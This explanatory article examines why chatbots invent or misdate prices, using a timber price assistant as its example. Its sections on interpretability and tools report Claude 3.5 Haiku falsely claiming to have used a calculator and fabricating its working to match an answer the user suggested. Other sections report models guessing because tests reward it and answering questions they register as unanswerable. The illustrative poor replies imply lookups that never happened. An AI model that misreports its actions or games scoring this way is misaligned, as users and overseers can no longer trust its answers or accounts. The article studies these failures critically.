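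A model can avoid the penalty without abstaining. Kalai and colleagues want it to give the most useful answer of which it is at least t confident, and for a price that can be a range. If the remembered price is US$520 and volatility is 35%, a range from about US$410 to US$660 has a 75% chance of containing the price 126 days later. At 8% volatility, a range from US$493 to US$549 has the same chance. The wider range may be too vague for a bid, but it accurately reflects how little can be inferred from an old futures price.

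This argument shows which behaviour the tests reward, but not how much of the guessing in real chatbots comes from the tests and how much remains from pretraining. Customer complaints also give developers a reason to reduce invented answers. Still, years of selecting models by their scores have probably had some effect.

Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the same scoring still rewards a guess when a search fails to produce a confident answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies the penalty idea to retrieval products, which answer from documents they fetch. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering improves the expected score only above 80% confidence. The companies that supply the products don't know about the penalty, so the test measures how readily each product abstains in ordinary use. That is more relevant to someone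 buying a timber price assistant than whether a model can follow a scoring rule printed in the question.

Stating a threshold may not be enough to make a model follow it. A model can decline more often when the instructions mention a penalty and still decline on the wrong questions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) studies stated scoring rules in open models.

### Training a model to state its confidence

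Developers can build the penalty into training as well. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method in which the model gives a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. Software can then withhold any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. In one version, the training reward is

v − (c − v)²,

where c is the stated confidence and v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards correct answers. The second takes away more the further the stated confidence is from the outcome.

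Suppose an answer has a 19% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.9, its average reward is about −0.47, because the answer is usually wrong and the penalty for being confidently wrong is large. If it states 0.19, the average reward is about 0.04, the highest possible for that answer. Stating the true chance, q, gives an average reward of q², so the reward also rises when the model finds answers that are more likely to be right.

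This suits a timber price assistant because the same model can serve customers with different tolerances for error. A merchant preparing a fixed-price bid might set the threshold at 95%, while someone planning a shed might accept 50%.

If the correct answers used in training come from the period that the model's training text covers, training will reward the model for high confidence in the prices it remembers. To teach caution about current prices, the developer must include questions whose correct answers come from after that period. The model can then learn that a price it remembers well is often wrong a few months later.

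### Familiar names and the decision to answer

Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, found a mechanism that could explain why a model answers when it lacks the fact. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, and published the work in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) introduces it for general readers.

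The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable ideas. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model had no information about anyone of that name and declined to answer. A group of "can't answer" features was active. The ordinary format of a conversation with a user was enough to activate them, so declining seems to be this model's default.

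When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features associated with familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes made the model express uncertainty.

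The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had also declined when they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

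A model could fail in the same way on a question about lumber. Terms such as "framing lumber" and "Random Lengths" are common in trade news, so a model may recognise them easily without having learned the price for a particular week. It would then be more likely to invent a price for a common two-by-four than for an obscure hardwood, where it would still tend to decline because the name is unfamiliar. Nobody in this work tested prices, so this is only a prediction, but it would be easy to check by asking for the prices of common and rare species.

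The evidence comes from a few questions put to one model. The researchers had to change the features by large amounts to get clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan question did not make the model decline. They conclude that they have found only part of the explanation. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) studies the same choice between answering and abstaining in ten open-weight models from five families, which should help show whether the account holds beyond Claude.

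### Inventing the result of a tool

A model can also make up how it got a number. In the same work, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. They traced the computation and found no sign of a real calculation, only a guess, though they note that their method could have missed one.

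In another version, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and gotten 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. The model worked backwards from 4 to get a cosine of 0.8, then explained it as if it had calculated the cosine directly. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to match.

Both kinds of error could occur in a conversation about lumber. A chatbot whose price feed has failed might write "I checked the exchange, and the September contract is at US$611". If a builder writes "My supplier says US$600 is the going rate, is that right?", the chatbot might reply with a calculation, including freight and duty, that comes to US$600. The original two examples come from one older model and an arithmetic problem, so they don't show how often current chatbots do this with prices. They do show that a chatbot's description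 of a lookup isn't evidence that the lookup happened.

Software logs are better evidence because they record every request to a search engine or feed. The developer of a timber price assistant can have a program compare the prices in a draft answer with the data that came back and the figures the user supplied. If a price appears in neither and doesn't follow from them by a stated calculation, the program can block it or label it as an estimate. When a feed fails, the program should give the model an explicit message such as "no price available", because the model may supply its own price if the result is empty.

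Such a check can't catch every error. If the feed returns a price for the wrong contract, the number will match the data and pass. A program that compares only digits could also accept an invented price of US$520 because 520 appears in another column, so it needs to compare the unit, the item and the date as well.

### How readily models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models would abstain from answering when they should, using 20 sets of questions. Some questions had no known answer, some left out necessary details or contained a false premise, and others depended on outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average.

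The reduction is an average over all these kinds of question, so it doesn't show how models handle outdated facts. It was also measured on models from 2025 or earlier. But the effect appeared even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which reasoning models receive special training. This fits the scoring argument, because that training commonly rewards a correct final answer, and a model can't earn the reward by declining to answer.

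Reasoning models may also detect the problem and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that they have some internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. Elbadry and colleagues found something similar in ordinary models. When they removed the pattern associated with changed facts from Llama 2's activations, all 300 answers they tested stayed the same, so the model wasn't using that pattern to answer.

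Models also differ in how often they abstain on questions about events after their training. In the tests by Pęzik and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b refused only about a third of such questions, while in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, Mistral Small abstained on 59% of the news questions it didn't search for. Mistral Small's answer choices included "not enough information", which may have made abstaining easier, and a builder who asks a chatbot for a price doesn't usually offer that option.

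### What abstention costs

Training a model to abstain more often helps only if it mostly abstains on the questions it would get wrong. A chatbot that refused every price question would never give a wrong price, but it would be useless for looking up prices.

FinDendro, the multiple-choice test of dated financial facts, gives a rough idea of how many correct answers a model can lose by abstaining. GPT-5 chose correctly on 76% of the 1,340 controlled facts, but its responses often denied knowledge of facts it could identify. If it had abstained in every such case of denied knowledge, about 43% of its responses would have been correct, 2% wrong and 55% abstentions. This would have prevented nearly all its errors but also removed more than two-fifths of its correct answers.

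Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Under ordinary scoring, answering everything would score 0.76 points and the cautious version 0.43. With a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer, the cautious version would score 0.36 and answering everything 0.04. The comparison favours guessing more than a real price question would, because a model choosing from four options can be right by chance.

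Kalai and colleagues note that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but they consider this impractical for general tests, since the harm varies so much between users. The developer of a timber price assistant is in a better position because the likely uses are few and easy to price. Let g be what the user gains from a correct answer and L what the user loses from a wrong one. Answering is worthwhile when pg is greater than (1 − p)L, which means when

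p > L/(L + g).

Suppose a correct price saves the user US$20 worth of time on the phone. For a shed that needs 200 board feet at US$520 per thousand, a 5% error costs US$5.20, and the chatbot should answer if its price has more than a 21% chance of being within that margin. For a house that needs 15,000 board feet, the same error costs US$390 and the threshold rises to 95%. A 126-day-old value of Madison's index has a 71% chance of being within the margin, so the chatbot should use it for the shed but not for the house.

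The chatbot can still help the person building the house by giving the February price with its date. Later market movements can't make it wrong as a February price. If the February report is in the conversation, the chatbot can give the report's price with much more than 95% confidence, provided it copies the number correctly. The builder still needs a current quotation before bidding, but can compare it with the February price.

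## One timber price question answered under four conditions

On 9 June 2026, a builder who is about to bid on a house asks a chatbot, "I need 15,000 board feet of framing lumber. What does it cost now?" Earlier that day, Lesprom Network had published the latest value of Madison's index, US$521 per thousand board feet for the week ending 5 June. At that wholesale price, the order costs 15 × US$521, or US$7,815.

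The chatbot answers this question four times below, each time with different information. All eight replies are illustrations, not the output of any real product.

### No search

Poor reply (illustration): "Framing lumber currently costs US$464 per thousand board feet, so your order will come to US$6,960."

Here is an illustration of a good reply: "I haven't looked up a current price. As far as I remember, framing lumber was around US$500 per thousand board feet at wholesale in early 2026. It's probably between US$445 and US$565 now, so your order would cost roughly US$6,700 to US$8,500. I'd suggest getting a quotation from your yard before you bid."

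The poor reply is about 11% too low. A builder who uses it in a fixed-price bid loses US$855 in profit. If the builder passes the cost on instead, the buyer pays about US$980 more for the house, because NAHB estimates that loan interest, brokers' fees and similar costs add nearly 15% to what the builder spends on materials. An 11% error in the other direction would make the bid US$860 too high, which could lose the builder the job.

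The reply would still be poor if the number had happened to be right, because "currently" implies that the chatbot looked it up.

The range in the good reply comes from the staleness formula, assuming a five-month-old price, a 5% standard deviation in the model's recall, and the 8% yearly volatility estimated for Madison's index. The total standard deviation is √(0.05² + 0.08² × 5/12), or 7.2%. Going 1.645 standard deviations either side of US$500 gives a range with a 90% chance of containing the current price, if the assumptions hold. At the 22% volatility estimated for futures, the range would be US$390 to US$640, so the chatbot has to match the volatility to the kind of price it recalled.

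### Only an old article

This time the chatbot searches, but the only useful page it finds is Boulard's *Lumber Pricers Provide Builders with Some Relief* (2026), a trade article from 20 January. The article is less than five months old, but its latest price data is for November 2025, more than six months before the question.

A poor reply, for illustration, might read, "Lumber prices are falling, according to Construction Reporter. Expect to pay a little under US$500 per thousand board feet, and less if you wait."

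An example of a good reply is, "I couldn't find a current price. The newest article I found is from 20 January 2026, and its price data ends in November 2025. Softwood lumber had become cheaper by then, but the article doesn't give a price per thousand board feet. Your yard can tell you today's price. Each US$10 difference in the price per thousand board feet changes the cost of your order by US$150."

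Boulard reported a decline during 2025. By June 2026 Madison's index had risen from US$497 in mid-February to US$521, and two weeks later it was at US$533. A builder who followed the advice to wait would have paid US$180 more for the order. The "little under US$500" figure isn't in the article, but the citation makes it look as though it is.

The article also contains a unit error. Boulard wrote that an average new house needs 15,000 square feet of framing lumber, but NAHB's figure is 15,000 board feet. Since a two-by-four counts as two inches thick, 15,000 square feet of it would be 30,000 board feet. A chatbot that changed the builder's quantity to match the article would double the wholesale cost to US$15,630.

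If the article had given a price of, say, US$500 for early December, the chatbot could have used it with that date. At 8% volatility, a six-month-old price of US$500 gives a 90% range of US$456 to US$549, or about US$6,800 to US$8,200 for the order. This range is narrower than the one from memory, even though the price is a month older, because a printed price has no recall error.

### Two current prices

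Now the search returns two recent pages. One is the Lesprom notice with Madison's index at US$521. The other gives US$916.62 as the framing lumber cost at the start of the quarter in RSMeans, a construction-cost database.

Poor reply (illustration): "Sources put framing lumber at about US$720 per thousand board feet, so budget US$10,800."

An illustrative good reply would be, "I found two different kinds of price. Madison's index, an average of wholesale prices, was US$521 per thousand board feet in the week ending 5 June, which makes your order US$7,815. The RSMeans price, which contractors use for estimating, was US$916.62 at the start of the quarter, which makes it US$13,749. Your yard's price will probably be above the wholesale figure, so I'd base the bid on its quotation."

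The poor reply averages the two numbers to get US$720. They are different kinds of price, so there is no reason to think any yard charges that amount. Averaging can make sense when two sources measure the same thing with some error.

A futures page would have added a third number. At the US$633.50 quoted on 18 June, the order would come to about US$9,500.

### A live data feed

Finally, the chatbot has a working feed. It returns the value 521 with the name of Madison's index, the unit, the currency and the week it covers.

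Poor reply (illustration): "The live price at 10:42 this morning is US$521 per thousand board feet. Your lumber will cost US$7,815."

For illustration, a good reply might read, "Madison's index, an average of wholesale prices, was US$521 per thousand board feet in the week ending 5 June, the latest available. At that price, your order would cost US$7,815. Your yard sets its own price, and plywood and other panels are extra."

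Both replies give the right number and do the arithmetic correctly. The poor one labels a four-day-old weekly average with the time of the request, and presents a wholesale price as what the builder will pay. The reminder about panels matters too, because NAHB counts more than 2,200 square feet of softwood plywood and 6,800 square feet of oriented strand board (pressed wood strands) in an average new house, on top of the 15,000 board feet.

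### Why the yard will quote a different price

The yard sells particular sizes and grades, while the index averages many items. The yard also has to cover delivery, storage and its own profit. NAHB explains that lumber retailers usually have little bargaining power over wholesalers, so their costs rise with the market and they pass the increase on to builders.

Two yards can also quote different prices on the same day. Wholesalers can't predict how long a price rise will last, and one that expects it to last two more months will buy more stock than one that expects two more weeks. Their costs then differ, and they may charge the yards different prices. Large builders generally have more buying power than small ones, which can also change the price.

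The builder can use their own records to estimate the yard's current price. Suppose the yard charged US$700 per thousand board feet in mid-February, when the index was US$497. If the ratio between the two prices has stayed the same, the yard would now charge about US$734, or US$11,000 for the order. The estimate is rough because yards raise prices faster than they lower them, but it is based on what this builder has paid.

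### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents describing how their models should behave. The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as guidance organised around five values. One of these is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The poor reply without a search is untruthful about all three, because it states an uncertain memory as current fact and implies a check that never took place.

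Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the Spec about made-up facts. A user tells ChatGPT to get a US$150 airline fee cancelled by any means necessary, but customer service says only bereaved passengers are exempt. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. A chatbot that can't find a lumber price should likewise say so, and can then offer an estimate.

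The Spec has ranked expressing uncertainty below not lying. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz lists "Do not lie" as a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" as a guideline in an early 2025 version. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users can explicitly override user-level rules, while guidelines are weak defaults that can give way to context. Under the early 2025 version, a builder who wrote "just the number, please" might have received US$500 without a range, but the request would not have justified inventing a price.

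Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, meaning claims the model presents as true. The rules don't cover statements that both sides know aren't sincere. Claude could therefore make up a lumber price for a trainee's practice bid, but not for a builder who wants the real one.

*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by Mowshowitz, lists being calibrated among the constitution's honesty properties. In forecasting, a calibrated source's 90% ranges contain the right answer about 90% of the time. A developer could test this by collecting a few hundred ranges like "US$445 to US$565" and counting how many contained the price on the day. The poor replies can't be tested this way because they give no range or level of confidence.

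Anthropic doesn't want Claude to be helpful in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way" and asks it to avoid excessive caveats. A reply that listed every published lumber price with a warning about each would be accurate but would hedge too much.

Both documents describe aims, which the models don't always meet. OpenAI has said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

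### Giving an estimate or withholding it

People disagree about whether a chatbot without a current price should give a number. An estimate helps the builder plan and catch large errors, such as an order that comes to US$15,630 because somebody confused square feet with board feet. The objection is that the first number people see anchors their judgement, pulling it towards that number even if they know it may be wrong.

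There is good evidence that anchoring affects price estimates and that experience doesn't prevent it. Northcraft and Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, had estate agents and students inspect a house and estimate its value. Everyone got the same information except the listing price. The agents' average estimate was about US$67,800 when the listing price was US$65,900, and about US$75,200 when it was US$83,900. Their average estimate rose by 41% of the difference in listing price, and they were less willing than the students to admit using the listing price.

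If the same share applied to the builder, seeing US$464 instead of US$521 would lower the builder's estimate by about US$23 per thousand board feet, or US$350 for the order. That error matters, but anchoring would also pull the builder towards an estimate that was nearly right. Without the chatbot's number, the builder would probably still anchor on the price of lumber from the last job, which may be older than the chatbot's.

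Wording can reduce the problem. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included first-person doubt, as in the title, participants agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still relied on some of the AI's wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant. This favours "I haven't looked up a current price" over "prices may vary".

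Giving a range also seems to reduce trust very little. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments, with 5,780 people, that added uncertainty to facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words instead of numbers. "Between US$445 and US$565" is therefore probably better than "about US$500, but this is uncertain".

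Sources are riskier. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random, and people who checked the citations trusted the answers less. The builder could easily believe the "little under US$500" figure just because it is attributed to Construction Reporter. None of these experiments varied the date attached to a figure, so they don't show whether "in early 2026" makes people more careful or just makes the number look better researched.

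The developers' documents favour giving the estimate. Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, and suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message. Of 1,000 people who ask what framing lumber costs, many will be planning a shed or a deck and need only a rough price. Giving everyone the estimate and telling those preparing a bid to get a quotation seems better than refusing them all to protect the few who would put the number straight into a bid. The new Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, also warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. Withholding a useful number because the builder might misuse it comes close to that.

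The better policy is therefore to give an estimate, with its date and a range, whenever the chatbot has some basis for one. The case for withholding is much stronger when it has no basis, because an invented number can anchor the builder just as firmly without telling them anything about the price. A timber merchant may still prefer an assistant that never estimates prices. Anthropic allows businesses to have Claude decline certain questions, but not to have it give false information that could deceive the customer.
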